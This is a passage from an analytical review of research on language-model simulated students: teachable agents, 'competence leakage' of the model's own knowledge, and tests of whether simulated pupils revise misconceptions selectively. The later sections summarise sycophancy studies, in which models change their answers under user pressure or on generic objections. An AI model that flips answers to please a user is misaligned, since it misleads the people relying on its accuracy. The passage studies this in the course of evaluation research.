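| "I taught AlgoBo effectively" (1 to 7) | 4.65 | 4.00 | 0.21 |

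The difference in knowledge-building is 0.71 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. But the percentages include the pupil's messages as well as the teacher's, and a thought-provoking question counts as knowledge-building even if nobody answers it well. Such questions rose from 1.8% to 5.7% of messages, which accounts for 3.9 of the 4.9 percentage points. Elaborations, in which someone extends an explanation or adds an example, went from 1.7% to 1.6%. Messages in which someone noticed an error or made a new connection rose from zero to 1.1%.

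Most of the main result could therefore come from behavior that the pupil's program forced. The published breakdown doesn't separate the pupil's questions from the teacher's, so readers can't use it to check this. It also contains some impossible figures, such as an average of zero with a spread of 2.7 points, so the individual rows may be unreliable.

Excluding discussion phases, conversations averaged about 11 messages with the plain pupil and 34 with the full system. At the rates above, elaborations and new connections together would rise from roughly 0.2 to 0.9 per conversation. This rough estimate suggests that participants got more out of the full system, partly because they talked to it for longer.

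The timer affected the type of question less than its schedule would suggest. Only 5.7% of messages, about one in 18, were thought-provoking questions. If the pupil had asked one in every third message of its own, the share would have been one in six, even without follow-ups. The annotators may have put many of the timed questions in other categories, such as asking for help. In the discussion phase, thought-provoking questions made up 35.1% of messages with Mode-shifting and 33.8% without it. Telling people to discuss the topic freely apparently raised the share much more than the timer did.

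No group had Mode-shifting without Teaching Helper, so the study can't separate their effects. In their comments, participants mostly credited the questions, and one called Mode-shifting the most important part of the system. Teaching Helper had no clear effect on how participants rated their own teaching. Simple commands, which Teaching Helper was supposed to discourage, made up 7.8% of problem-solving messages with the full system and 0.6% without it.

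The team did not test what participants had learned, because they assumed that one session would be too short to make a measurable difference. The higher rating for discovering new knowledge is therefore the participants' own impression. The trials with SimStudent are better evidence for effects on test scores, and those effects were small or limited to some students.

The ratings of how much the pupil seemed like a struggling student are more informative about simulated ignorance. Both pupils started with the same gaps and used the same method to limit their answers, but the one that asked more questions seemed more like a beginner. A designer who judges ignorance by users' impressions could mistake better questions for better control of what the pupil knows.

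Some participants found the timing disruptive. One complained of often getting random questions from the pupil while writing code. When teachers asked the pupil what it thought, it sometimes replied with a question because the timer had put it in questioner mode. Another participant said the questions were repetitive. Jin and colleagues suggest timing the questions to the context or letting users set their frequency, and they suspect a trade-off between prompting teachers to think and letting them lead. SimStudent avoids part of the problem because each opening question follows directly from the step it is about.

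### Questions that reveal what the answers conceal

Mode-shifting gives much better control over how often the pupil asks questions than over what those questions reveal. The published prompts for the thinking questions include only the recent conversation and the name of the topic, not the knowledge state. The questions GPT-4 writes can therefore draw on information from its training that isn't in the knowledge state, even though Reflect-Respond restricts the pupil's answers.

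In a worked example in the prompt for discussion questions, the teacher has just explained linear search, which checks a list one item at a time. The pupil says this could be slow, suggests hashing as a way to find an item's position instantly, and asks whether it would work here. In another example, the pupil connects a search algorithm to Polish notation, a way of writing arithmetic with the operator first. In both cases GPT-4 is following the prompt, which asks for a new algorithm or real-life example that the teacher may not have heard of.

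This design has a reasonable defence. A real beginner might have heard of hashing from a friend, and the pupil presents it as hearsay. The question also gives the teacher something new to think about, which is the purpose of the discussion phase. The pupil can know that hashing exists without knowing how to update the range.

The same kind of prompt can also make the pupil ask about knowledge it is supposed to lack. If the teacher has only said that "the ends change", GPT-4, as the pupil, could ask why the lower end skips the midpoint, and so state half of the rule. Reflect-Respond might then record that half as a lesson, as it might anything else the pupil reveals. Jin and colleagues did not test for this, because their knowledge tests scored only the pupil's answers to multiple-choice questions.

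A later question generator shows the leak more clearly. Shahriar and Matsuda's *I am confused! How to differentiate between…?* (2024) describes ExpectAdapt, which uses GPT-3.5 to write follow-up questions for SimStudent. One prompt tells the model to act as an expert tutor and write an ideal answer to the pupil's question. A second has it compare that answer with the conversation, find a point the teacher hasn't made, and write a question about it, so the pupil's follow-up starts from an expert's knowledge.

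In one of Shahriar and Matsuda's examples, the pupil suggests adding 3 to both sides of 3 − 2x = 4. The teacher disagrees and mistakenly tells it to add 2. The pupil then asks, "Why can't I perform subtract 3?", which is the right step but one that nobody had mentioned. Shahriar and Matsuda call such questions overly corrective and added a check that compares the teacher's answers with the ideal one. The questioning ends if the answers match completely or if the model can't determine whether they do. This may prevent some overly corrective questions, but when the answers clearly differ, the pupil still asks a question based on the expert's answer. In a worked example that they kept, the teacher has failed to mention that an equation has two variable terms, and the pupil asks how two equations differ in their number of variable terms.

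The timing of a question can also reveal a mistake. If a pupil asks a follow-up only after a wrong statement, the teacher will soon learn that a follow-up means a mistake, even if the pupil only ever asks "Can you elaborate?" To avoid this, the program must not use the right answer when deciding whether to ask. The 2021 protocol mostly meets this requirement, since its decision depends on whether a statement is vague or conflicts with what the pupil has learned.

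Questions based on expert knowledge would be easier to justify if they taught people more, but the evidence for that is weak. Shahriar and Matsuda compared nine students who used ExpectAdapt with the two groups from their 2023 trial:

| Follow-up questions | Students | Problems taught | Seconds spent answering, per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 64 | 2.8 |
| Fixed, such as "explain more" | 17 | 61 | 8.9 |
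| Written by ExpectAdapt | 9 | 27 | 21.4 |

The two groups with follow-ups did equally well on the final test (p = 0.88). Shahriar and Matsuda emphasise that the ExpectAdapt group did so with fewer than half as many problems. But multiplying the averages shows that the groups spent a similar amount of time answering questions, about nine minutes in the fixed group and ten in the ExpectAdapt group. The nine students also joined later, through the networks of earlier participants, and were not randomly assigned to their group.

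For a pupil that has to stay ignorant, fixed follow-ups therefore look like the better choice. They reveal almost nothing, and in this comparison they worked equally well. A designer who wants more varied questions could give the generator the knowledge state and reject any question containing an idea that is in neither the knowledge state nor the teacher's messages. In an example from the prompts in Jin and colleagues' paper, a teacher who earlier described searching a sorted array tells the pupil that sorting isn't necessary. The pupil points out the earlier statement and asks whether it misunderstood. This question would pass the check because everything in it came from the teacher.

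### Questions from a model that needs the answers

A teachable agent usually asks questions for the teacher's benefit, since the underlying model can already answer them. *INTERACT* (Kendapadi, Zaman et al., 2025) instead studied a model that asks for information it lacks. A "student" model questioned a "teacher" model that had access to a document or image the student couldn't see. The 1,347 items included song lyrics, news articles, film plots and academic papers, all published after December 2023 so that they would not be in the models' training data.

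The student asked one question per round for five rounds and took a nine-question quiz after each round. On the texts, GPT-4o-mini's average score rose from 47.9% to 73.7%. When it started with a written lesson, it scored 78.8% before asking anything and 81.2% after five rounds. The model learned useful information by asking questions, but it learned less from five questions than from the lesson alone.

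Even here, the student started with more knowledge than intended. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered 71.5% of the questions about news articles with no lesson or dialogue, although the team had tried to remove questions the model could answer without the text. Choosing recent material is a simple way to get a student with real gaps in its knowledge, but a designer still has to test for those gaps. This approach also can't help with binary search, which every current model has already learned.

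The quality of the student's own questions seems to have mattered little. Kendapadi and colleagues gave models the transcript of another model's dialogue in place of their own. Without a written lesson, this swap changed Llama 3.1 8B's scores by less than 3 points in each type of text, and the larger 70B version's by at most about 4. The other model's transcript worked about as well as the model's own, which suggests that reading someone else's dialogue can replace taking part, although the paper concludes that it can't. The models benefited from the information in the answers, regardless of who had asked for it.

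The team also tried to predict learning gains from 53 features of the dialogues, including the complexity of the language and how closely the questions matched the quiz. For most types of text, the features explained almost none of the variation in gains. They explained the most for song lyrics, at 14%. A designer can't assume that sophisticated-looking questions are useful to the asker or to a human teacher.

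### Measuring whether the questioning lasts

None of these studies measured whether the frequency and type of an agent's questions stay constant over a long conversation. Jin and colleagues report averages for each phase of a lesson. Shahriar and Matsuda chart how students' answers changed across 30 opening questions, but the agent's questions followed a script. *INTERACT* fixed the frequency at one question per round, and its quizzes measured what the student had learned.

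A direct test could use a scripted teacher who leaves out a reason at known points. For the binary search pupil, the script might have ten gaps in the first 50 messages and ten in the last 50, spread among complete explanations. The tester would count how many gaps the pupil asks about in each half, and how often it asks when nothing is missing. A pupil that questions eight of the early gaps but only three of the late ones is following its question rule less often, even if it asks as many questions in the second half as in the first.

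A tester who only counted questions would miss that change, especially if the pupil asked on a timer. The pupil could keep asking every third message while its questions changed from "Why must the list be sorted?" to "Can you tell me more?" The tester would therefore also have to label each question's type and check whether the question contains anything that the teacher hasn't said and the knowledge state doesn't include.

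## How the model's own knowledge reaches its answers

A profile, a summary, a knowledge state and a question schedule all control the text a model reads. None of them changes what the model learned in training, so a simulated beginner can still ask about `mid + 1`. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, call this problem the competence paradox: developers take a model trained to be good at almost everything and ask it to behave like someone with partial knowledge and stable misconceptions. (This is a different team from the one that built LearnerAgent.)

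One of Yuan and colleagues' main worries is that simulated pupils could mislead trainee teachers. If a simulated pupil masters a hard idea right after a simple hint, the trainee may conclude that simple hints are enough. They call such a simulator a "pedagogical placebo" because practising with it seems to work but teaches bad habits.

### Why a prompt cannot make a model forget

Unlike a student who has never learned binary search, a model playing one still has the method in its parameters. The prompt only shifts which words are likely to come next. Telling the model "You do not understand how to update the range" makes a confused reply more likely, but a half-written loop in the conversation also makes the correct next line more likely. Yuan and colleagues mean this when they write that a model cannot "unknow" a method: its expert knowledge still shapes how it arrives at a reply, even when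 it plays a novice.

Training also strongly biases models toward correct answers. The researcher Ekaterina Kochmar told Education Week (2025) that this makes it very difficult to force them to answer anything incorrectly. Simulating a student is harder still, because the errors must follow a particular pattern. Kochmar gave the example of a pupil who misunderstands the order of operations in arithmetic, a mistake that a model would need specific instructions to make.

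Those instructions can also reveal the knowledge they are meant to withhold. A profile with the line "does not know that the lower end moves to just past the midpoint" contains the rule the pupil is supposed to lack. "Does not know which end of the range to move" is safer because it identifies what the pupil doesn't know without stating the rule.

The paradox of unknowing explains why models leak knowledge by default, but not how often they do so under a given design. People who know a subject can feign ignorance. Yuan and colleagues mention that expert tutors do this to draw out explanations, though they complain that it takes too much labour. A model likewise only has to keep its knowledge out of its words, and the simulated students in AdaTutor mostly did this on word problems.

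Yuan and colleagues did not try to measure that. They reviewed 73 papers on simulated students and proposed a framework, and they say they ran no experiments. Their argument also does not rule out removing some of the model's knowledge by further training.

### What a valid simulated student has to do

Yuan and colleagues define the task as producing replies that stay inside an "epistemic boundary". The boundary specifies which concepts, strategies and resources the learner can use at a given moment, and which gaps or misconceptions produce its errors. They set three requirements, which are easiest to see with the binary search pupil who always moves the wrong end of the range:

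- **Fidelity of error.** The pupil applies its misconception wherever it is relevant. It should move the wrong end whether it is searching for 44 in a list of numbers or for a name in a phone book.
- **Epistemic consistency.** Its mistakes and explanations follow from the stated boundary, and stay the same over many turns and across problems with the same structure. A pupil that misses 44 because it miscounted the positions has given a wrong answer for an unrelated reason.
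- **Boundary of competence.** Everywhere else, it performs at its assumed level, without expert shortcuts or random mistakes. The pupil can still find the midpoint and write a `while` loop.

A model could meet none of these and still get a believable test score. If it got half the questions wrong at random, its total might match a real beginner's, but a teacher would find no misconception behind the errors to correct.

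### Five levels of specifying what the pupil knows

Yuan and colleagues want every developer of a simulated student to declare how far they have specified its knowledge. They define five levels, from E0 to E4. They did not classify the pupils discussed here, so the last column of this table applies their definitions:

| Level | What the developer specifies | Binary search pupil |
|---|---|---|
| E0, unspecified | No limits on what the learner knows | A model with the prompt "act like a beginner" |
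| E1, static bounded | A fixed set of knowledge and gaps | The GPT-4 pupil in the formative study, whose prompt named its gaps |
| E2, curriculum-indexed | A state that changes according to a stated rule | The Reflect-Respond pupil, with its lists of facts and code |
| E3, misconception-structured | Misconceptions that cause the errors | A pupil that moves the wrong end in every equivalent problem |
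| E4, calibrated or learned | A state and changes fitted to data from real learners | A pupil fitted to records of novices learning binary search |

Reflect-Respond meets Yuan and colleagues' checklist for level E2. It has a stored state and a rule for changing it, and different records led to different answers. The checklist also accepts a hint or feedback as a reason to update. The level's name fits Reflect-Respond poorly, though, because the pupil's record is updated by a conversation rather than a curriculum.

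Jin and colleagues were aiming at something like E3 when they put reversed code in the binary search pupil's record. E3 requires the same misconception to produce similar errors across equivalent tasks. The pupil didn't make those errors, so it stays at E2.

A level describes what the developer wrote down, which may differ from what the pupil does. The GPT-4 pupil had a clear E1 specification but explained its gaps to its teachers. Simulated students in GPTeach, a system for training teaching assistants that Yuan and colleagues place at E1, also sometimes solved the code too quickly. The E1 checklist requires a developer to list what the student doesn't know and identify where the system enforces that limit. Prompt text counts as enforcement, and the checklist doesn't require evidence that the limit holds.

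The levels also aren't strictly cumulative in practice. Under the checklist, a system must meet the requirements of every lower level, so a pupil with one permanent misconception can't get past E1, because E2 requires a state that changes. Generative Students answer multiple-choice questions from profiles of mastered, unknown and confused concepts. Yuan and colleagues assign them E3, yet describe no rule for updating those profiles. A developer would do better to publish answers to the checklist than to quote a level.

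Their review also describes a control that doesn't depend on the model to withhold its own knowledge. In MATHVC, a virtual maths classroom, each simulated student has a structured list of the variables it knows or misunderstands. If the model's reply refers to a variable outside that list, a controller filters the reply or has the model rewrite it. For the binary search pupil, a similar check could catch `mid + 1` before the teacher saw it. But it would miss a subtler leak, in which the model correctly chooses whether to move `low` or `high`, because the pupil knows both variables.

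### What leaked from three simulated children

*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) provides some of the measurements that the theory lacks. The researchers studied conversations in which trainee and practising teachers tried out their skills on simulated children, using systems developed at Educational Testing Service, a US testing organisation. They use the term "competence leakage" for the model's own knowledge reaching its answers.

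The three children had detailed profiles. Cecilia, in first grade, adds by drawing circles and counting on from whichever number comes first, and doesn't know that 6 + 2 equals 2 + 6. Raphael, in third grade, can't borrow when he subtracts, so he takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column and gets 351 for 325 − 74 instead of 251. Caleb, in fifth grade, identifies a mystery powder by checking all five of its properties and doesn't realise that fewer would be enough.

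Raphael's profile is a good specification because it predicts a definite answer to almost any problem. When a teacher asked how many apples would be left after taking 30 from 325, he should have said 315, but the model gave the correct answer, 295. Xu and colleagues call this knowledge leakage, meaning that the pupil skips its misconception or uses a method it shouldn't have.

In the paper, "metacognition leakage" means that a pupil notices an error it shouldn't notice, or learns when its profile forbids learning. In the paper's example, the teacher offers Raphael a hint, and he explains that he went wrong by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger one each time. The model could have taken this explanation from the profile, which describes the misconception in nearly the same words, so training may not be the main source of the leak.

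The dataset has 130 transcripts with 3,339 replies from the simulated children. Human annotators had already marked the replies that broke the profile:

| Task | Model | Replies | Violations | Knowledge leakage, share of violations | Metacognition leakage, share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | GPT-4o | 958 | 181 | 36.5% | 7.7% |
| Subtraction | GPT-5.3-chat | 1,768 | 251 | 66.9% | 12.4% |
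| Science | GPT-5.3-chat | 613 | 56 | 55.4% | 10.7% |

The violations add up to 488, or about 15% of the replies. This doesn't estimate how often simulated children reveal knowledge they shouldn't have, because Xu and colleagues chose transcripts with at least one violation and also counted violations that had nothing to do with knowing too much. If any conversations in the full collection had no violations, the overall violation rate must be lower.

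Xu and colleagues conclude that over-competence, which covers both kinds of leakage, predominates in all three tasks. It accounts for more than half of the violations in subtraction and science, but at most 44% in addition, so most of that pupil's violations were of other kinds. Some profiles are easy to break in other ways. Cecilia must refuse any sum of 21 or more with the words "That is too many", and must never explain that she can only count to 20. A pupil can also fail by knowing too little. When asked to take 70 from 120, Raphael should confidently answer 150, and "I don't know" counts as a violation.

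Xu and colleagues point out that they didn't control what the teachers asked. A teacher who mostly sets problems gives the model many chances to calculate correctly and few to reflect on its mistakes, so the gap between knowledge leakage and metacognition leakage doesn't show that self-awareness is easier to suppress.

Four language models sorted each violation into these categories. At least three of them agreed in 78% of cases, and people classified the rest. A human reviewer checked 30 of the cases where the models had agreed and chose the same category 93% of the time. Since people had found the violations, this part of the study is fairly reliable.

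These profiles forbid lasting learning. If a teacher shows Raphael how to borrow, he may follow the directions briefly but must return to his own method on the next problem. A teachable agent should sometimes keep using what it was taught, which this study counts as a leak. When a pupil should give up a misconception after feedback is a separate question.

### The same question, with and without a conversation

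Xu and colleagues then tested whether leaks would come back. They took cases of over-competence from the subtraction and science tasks and kept two things fixed, the profile and the teacher's last question before the leak. They varied how the model received the earlier conversation, and ran each case three times with each model. For GPT-5.3-chat, which had produced the original leaks, these are the percentages of new replies that broke the profile:

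| How the model received the earlier conversation | Subtraction | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all, only the question | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| As text in the system prompt, after the profile | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| As the original sequence of messages | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| As a new conversation, in which the model wrote all the pupil's replies | 70.0% | 33.3% |

The paper calls these rates "recurrence", but they count any violation at the same point, even one that differs from the earlier violation. The isolated question produced the lowest rate in four of the five model configurations.

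Much of the leakage needs no conversation. Given only a profile and one question, GPT-5.3-chat broke Raphael's profile in more than six out of ten replies. A question such as 325 minus 30 is enough to bring out the right answer, and a request for the loop might do the same with the binary search pupil.

Conversation seems to make the model leak more, but the table probably exaggerates the effect. Xu and colleagues picked cases in which GPT-5.3-chat had leaked after exactly these conversations, then tested the same model with and without them. That selection alone would produce some drop in leaks when the conversation is removed. A balanced test would also include questions that the model had handled well in conversation, to see how many it fails in isolation.

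The replayed conversations may also contain earlier leaks, since the subtraction transcripts averaged more than five violations each. If Raphael has already subtracted correctly in the conversation, the model may let him do it again to stay consistent. When the model wrote all of the pupil's replies itself, any leaks in the history were its own, and the rate was 70.0% instead of 88.3%. That fits the explanation, but this setup also used an adapter, another language model that adjusted the teacher's lines so that the new conversation made sense.

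The newly written conversation is the closest to a real lesson with that model. Compared with the isolated question, it raised the rate by about 8 points in subtraction and 12 in science, far less than the 25 to 28 points for the version in the system prompt. The paper doesn't give the number of cases, but the percentages fit small samples of 20 in subtraction and 17 in science, with each case run three times. If so, the 8-point difference in subtraction is five replies out of 60.

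Judging adds more uncertainty. The four language models also decided whether each new reply broke the profile, and at least three agreed in 86% of evaluations. When people reviewed about 200 of those, they agreed with the majority only 81% of the time. An error rate of nearly one in five could easily hide or create a difference of a few points. The judges also saw the original leak and the annotator's reason for marking it, which might have made them more likely to find another, even though they were told not to assume it had recurred. For the isolated question, they had no conversation to compare the reply with and so had fewer grounds for calling it a violation.

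### Why the system prompt version matters for stored memory

The version that puts the conversation in the system prompt comes closest to testing a memory system, though none of the four does. In that version, the model reads a record of the past alongside its profile, and only the new question arrives as a live message. Letta's memory files and RecurrentGPT's summaries reach the model in much the same way.

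If the comparison holds, storing the lesson does little to keep the model's own knowledge out of the pupil's answers. GPT-5.3-chat had its highest rates in this condition on both tasks. They were only slightly higher than with the ordinary sequence of messages (by one reply in subtraction and five in science, if the case counts above are right), so there's no good evidence that a stored record is worse than a live conversation, but nothing in the results suggests that it is better.

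This inference is limited because Xu and colleagues put the whole conversation in the system prompt word for word, while a memory system usually selects or summarises. A summary could help by leaving out the pupil's earlier leaks, or it could record one as fact, such as "Raphael can subtract 30 from 325." A developer who stores lessons should therefore check the pupil's replies against the profile before saving them.

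### Stronger models and longer reasoning

Xu and colleagues tested five configurations: GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.3-chat, and GPT-5.5 with its reasoning effort set to none or to high. Reasoning effort controls how much a model works through a problem before it replies. In general, the more capable models broke the profile less often. The comparison is limited because all the models come from OpenAI, GPT-5.3-chat was at a disadvantage since the cases were its own past failures, and GPT-5.5 was one of the four judges of its own replies.

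More reasoning did not reliably reduce leakage. With only the isolated question, GPT-5.5 leaked slightly less at high reasoning effort than at none, but it leaked more in all three versions with a conversation. This comparison is cleaner because the underlying model stayed the same. One plausible explanation is that a model that reasons at length about 325 − 74 will probably work out 251 and then have to set it aside. In a conversation, it may also reason about what the teacher wants to hear. Xu and colleagues did not examine the reasoning, so neither explanation has direct support.

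*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about stronger models, finding that more capable models were worse at simulating fifth-graders. It compared simulated fifth-graders with real ones on a Norwegian reading test. The real children answered 68.7% of the questions correctly on average, with widely varying scores, while the simulated children answered almost all of them correctly. The mismatch was measured with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. A separate group of real children had a divergence of 0.006, and the flagship models had divergences between 0.634 and 0.773. Random guessing came closer to the real children than any flagship model did.

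Differences between the prompts may explain the disagreement. The model playing a Norwegian fifth-grader received a text, a question and an instruction to answer as a typical child of 10 or 11 would, along with a reminder that the child may not always be right. The prompt didn't specify which questions the child should get wrong, which makes it E0 on Yuan and colleagues' scale. Raphael's profile, by contrast, included an exact procedure for getting subtraction wrong. A stronger model is better at following a precise procedure, but it also has more knowledge to fall back on when its instructions are vague. Running the same models on the same questions with both kinds of prompt would test this explanation.

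The practical conclusion for a developer is to write down the error as well as the child's age. As models improve, the prompt "beginner" will probably work less well, while "when the middle item is too small, keep the lower half" may work better. *One LLM Does Not Simulate All Students* (Que, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead assigns different language models to students according to their ability. As with the suggestion to use GPT-3.5, a weaker model may make mistakes where the student would not.

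### Measuring over-knowledge

In *Can LLMs Interpret Psychometric Parameters?*, Fukuhara and Domingue (2026) approach the problem from test design, quantifying what they call "over-knowledge" in simulated students. Psychometric parameters are numbers that describe a test or the people who take it, such as a question's difficulty or a student's ability. Xu and colleagues cite the paper as raising the same concern as their own results.

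The simplest model in item response theory, the branch of statistics that estimates these numbers, shows how an excess of knowledge could become a number. It gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−b))

where θ is the student's ability and *b* is the difficulty of the question, on the same scale. A student with an ability of −1 should answer a question of difficulty 1 correctly about 12% of the time. Suppose a model playing that student gets 90% of such questions right. That is how a student with an ability of about 3.2 would perform, so the simulated student is about 4.2 units too able.

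However, a single ability score can hide where the model's own knowledge leaks into its answers. A simulated pupil could miss easy questions about sorted lists, answer hard ones about the range update, and still get a believable total. An earlier paper, *Psychometric Alignment* (2024), estimates how difficult each question is for people and, separately, for language models, then calculates the correlation between the two sets of difficulties. If the range update is hard for real beginners but easy for simulated ones, the correlation falls even when the average scores match.

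*From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026) connects the errors to an individual profile. It used 379 algebra questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test, and five profiles of students with different strengths. One measure compares a simulated student's error rates on questions that need a weak skill and questions that need a strong one. A finer check tests whether the student's lowest mastery score among the chain of skills behind each question predicts the answer. If a pupil asked to write a complete binary search is weakest at updating the range, the check uses that score, however good the pupil is at finding midpoints.

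Measures like these can separate leakage from general weakness, which a total score would mix together. A pupil is leaking if it rarely fails questions about the range update, and too weak if it often fails questions about midpoints.

The paper criticizes common prompting methods for letting the model decide whether the student it is playing answers correctly. The model tends to perform at its own level, even when its instructions describe a student with low mastery. A program could instead decide whether the answer should be correct, then have the model write it. This is fairly easy for a multiple-choice test that lists the skills each question requires. A teacher's message has no such list, so in a live lesson the program would first have to work out which skills the reply needs.

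## Revising a belief only when the teaching addresses it

A simulated pupil that never leaked anything could still be useless for training teachers. If Raphael kept subtracting the smaller digit from the larger one however well a trainee explained borrowing, the trainee would learn nothing about which explanations work. Yuan and colleagues therefore want the specification of a simulated learner to include whether and how its knowledge changes with instruction.

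The hard part is selective updating, which means changing a belief only when feedback addresses its cause. If Raphael updated selectively, he would stop swapping the digits after an explanation of why the swap is wrong, but he would keep swapping them after "try again" or a correction of a mistake he hadn't made.

Research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to change its answers to suit the user, mostly concerns right answers that turn wrong under pressure. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls this regressive sycophancy. It calls the change from wrong to right progressive sycophancy and leaves it out of its main measure as "not clearly an error". In a simulated pupil with a misconception, however, that change is an error. This sycophantic correction happens when the pupil treats any objection as a reason to produce the right answer.

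### Three kinds of feedback on one subtraction

Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, built a test for this. A model plays a pupil who has given a wrong answer, and a teacher responds with one of three kinds of feedback. Take Raphael's answer of 351 to 325 − 74, where he took 2 from 7 in the tens column:

| Feedback | What the teacher might say | What a selective pupil does |
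|---|---|---|
| Targeted, about the pupil's own misconception | "You took 2 from 7, but the problem asks you to take 7 from 2." | Changes the answer |
| Misaligned, about a different misconception | "Line the numbers up from the right, so that the 7 goes under the 2." | Keeps it, since he had lined them up correctly |
| Generic | "That's not the right answer. Can you try again?" | Keeps it |

The generic sentence comes from the experiment, and the other two are invented. Misaligned feedback is a sensible correction for a different pupil working on the same kind of problem, so a model can't rule it out as off topic.

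A flip is a change from the pupil's wrong answer to the correct one. If F_T, F_M and F_G are the flip rates after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback, the Selective Flip Score is

SFS = F_T − (F_M + F_G) / 2

A perfectly selective pupil scores 1. Pupils that always flip and pupils that never flip both score 0, so the score is informative only alongside the three rates. The subtraction matters because a plain count of flips would treat good learning as a fault. *FIGS* (2026) applied a flip-based measure to 55 conversations in which the user brought valid new evidence, and it recorded a flip in 25 of them. Conversely, *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) points out that a model's willingness to update doesn't make it selective.

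For example, Llama 3.3 70B flipped at rates of 0.91, 0.89 and 0.73 on Malrule, a set of maths problems paired with the wrong answers that particular faulty rules produce. Its score is the first rate minus the mean of the other two, or 0.91 − 0.81 = 0.10.

Even that low score overstates Llama's selectivity. The rates after targeted and misaligned feedback differ by only 0.02. The other 0.08 comes from the generic condition, in which the model flipped less often. Llama responded more to a detailed objection than to a bare one, but whether the objection addressed its own mistake made little difference.

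### Seven models that gave up their mistakes

The team tested seven models with 4 to 120 billion parameters on 1,000 Malrule problems and about 1,000 multiple-choice questions from Eedi, a dataset that labels wrong options with the misconceptions behind them. The base prompt described the model as a student who believed the answer was correct. A reflective version added an instruction to consider whether the feedback connected to how the student had approached the problem.

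| Model | Selective Flip Score | Targeted rate minus misaligned rate | Flip rate after generic feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 to 0.14 | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.47 to 0.59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.08 to 0.14 | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.66 to 0.78 |
| Three Qwen3 and two GPT-OSS models | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.92 to 0.98 |

The ranges cover both datasets and both prompts. The reflective prompt made no meaningful difference, so asking a model to be selective is not enough.

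The team then tried to make the models commit to the mistake by having each one explain its wrong answer in one sentence before any feedback. GPT-4o-mini judged that several of the stronger models wrote coherent explanations that matched the intended misconception. But these models dropped the misconception as soon as they received feedback, and the scores stayed about as low as before. Qwen3-4B became less stable, with more new wrong answers and more confused replies.

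A simulated pupil can explain a misconception convincingly and give it up one message later, so someone who reads only its first few answers may miss the problem.

### Deferring to the teacher or solving the problem again

Do and colleagues conclude that any sign that their answer is wrong prompts the models to solve the problem again from their own knowledge, whatever the feedback was about.

In one of their cases, a pupil has answered 13 to the equation |x + 1| = −14, which has no solution because an absolute value can't be negative. The misaligned feedback addressed a different mistake, splitting up the expression inside the bars incorrectly. Qwen3-80B-Thinking, playing the pupil, replied that it had forgotten that absolute values can't be negative and gave the correct answer, although nobody in the conversation had mentioned that rule.

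The generic condition is stronger evidence because it covers every problem. "That's not the right answer" contains no mathematics, so a correct answer that follows must come from the model's existing knowledge. It is less clear why the model changed its answer, and the reason could still be deference to the teacher.

Five of the seven simulated pupils gave up their wrong answers more than nine times in ten. Other studies suggest that deference alone would not produce rates this high. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier work in which a bare "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that such a question changed only 4 to 11% of answers, and explicit false pressure 15 to 34%. The comparison is loose because the pupils were told "that's not the right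 answer", which is blunter than a question, and because their mistakes were assigned to them, while the models in the other studies had chosen their own answers.

Llama 3.1 8B appears in two studies, which allows a better comparison. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often models abandon a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. On AQuA, a set of maths word problems, Llama 3.1 8B did so 87.1% of the time and Qwen3-8B only 3.9%. Among the simulated pupils, however, Llama 3.1 8B flipped least, while Qwen3-4B flipped at least 92% of the time after generic feedback. This is the opposite of what we would expect if deference explained the flips. The ability to solve the problem fits the pattern much better, although the two studies used different problems and different Qwen models.

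As further support, Do and colleagues cite a correlation between higher model capability and lower scores. They measured capability by the flip rate after generic feedback, which the formula for the score subtracts, so part of the correlation results from the formula and the support is weaker than it seems. They also describe the reasoning version of Qwen3-80B as less selective than the ordinary one, but both scored 0.01 in every condition, to two decimal places.

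The test also lacks a control condition in which nobody objects to the pupil's answer. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations with eleven models, with and without the user's objection, so they could subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. They also found that one model re-derived its answer under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. A single flip rate would hide this difference. For simulated pupils, the teacher in the control condition would only ask what the pupil thinks the answer is. Some pupils would probably correct themselves even then, since models playing a child reveal knowledge the child shouldn't have without any feedback.

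### When the misconception is in memory

The prompts contained the problem and the wrong answer, but not the misconception. To be selective, a model had to infer the digit swap from 351 and compare it with the teacher's explanation. Some wrong answers fit several misconceptions, so the model might not have been able to tell which one it was supposed to have.

The near-zero scores therefore show that assigning a model a role and a wrong answer doesn't make it hold on to a belief. They don't show what an agent would do if its memory contained "I always take the smaller digit from the larger one" and it could check each feedback message against that line.

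The experiment with explanations comes closest, because the stronger models had put the misconception into the conversation themselves, but this didn't help. However, a one-sentence explanation is not an instruction to keep believing something, and the form of the stored text may matter. Huang and Zhang found that a worked derivation planted in a model's earlier turn can keep the model from changing its answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. A profile that includes a worked wrong subtraction may preserve the misconception better than one that only names the error, though nobody has tested this with the three kinds of feedback.

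The Selective Flip Score can also reward the wrong behavior. The model that wrote the targeted feedback had instructions to explain why the pupil's approach was wrong without solving the problem. After reading it, Raphael would know that he can't swap the digits but still wouldn't know how to borrow, so a faithful simulation of him should get stuck. That simulation would get no credit, while a model that supplied the borrowing from its own knowledge would get it. The score works better for pupils whose misconception has displaced a method they already know.

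### Training models to respond to the right feedback

Do and colleagues also trained two of the smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, to be selective. They began with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, in this case suitable pupil replies to each kind of feedback. It raised the Selective Flip Score in every case:

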